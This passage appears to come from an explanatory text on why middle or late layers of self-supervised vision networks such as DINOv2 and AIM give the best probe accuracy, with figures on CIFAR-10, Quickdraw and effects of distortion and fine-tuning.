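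| DINOv2 | Give altered copies of a picture similar outputs | Last |
| AIM | Predict the next patch | Middle |

They conclude that predicting a sequence piece by piece makes middle layers best, in vision as in language. But the five networks differ in other ways, and *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites studies in which middle layers were also best for classification in networks trained to colour pictures, a task that need not involve predicting a sequence. A network that predicts patches in order can also still have a good last layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, the last layer of AIMv2, a later relative of AIM, reached 98.1% on CIFAR-10, only 0.3 points below the best position in the network.

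A simpler explanation is that late layers specialise in the training task, and some training tasks resemble object recognition more than others. DINOv2 learns to ignore changes that leave the content of a picture recognisable, which also helps identify objects. A network that predicts the next patch or the missing colours needs details in its late layers that matter less for naming the object.

The last layer can therefore look general when tested on familiar pictures but less so on unfamiliar ones. For a DINOv2 network with 307 million parameters, using the best position instead of the last layer's output raised accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 but by 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a collection of simple drawings. Across 18 datasets and 15 networks, including some trained with labels, the gain tended to be larger on datasets where the networks did worse, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Some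 of the gain came from choosing a different position within a layer, and the best position was still most often in the last layer.

The best layer for a probe is closer to the input when the data are less familiar. Distorting CIFAR-10 test pictures also moved the best layer closer to the input. After fine-tuning on the new data, however, probe accuracy rose all the way to the last layers, which had adapted to the new task.

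The claim that late layers specialise also holds for networks trained without labels. These layers specialise in the training task and the kinds of picture used, which may or may not hurt performance on other tasks or pictures. The experiments provide no evidence that neural collapse also occurs in these networks, because they measured accuracy rather than clustering. Without labels, there are also no given classes for the activations to collapse onto.
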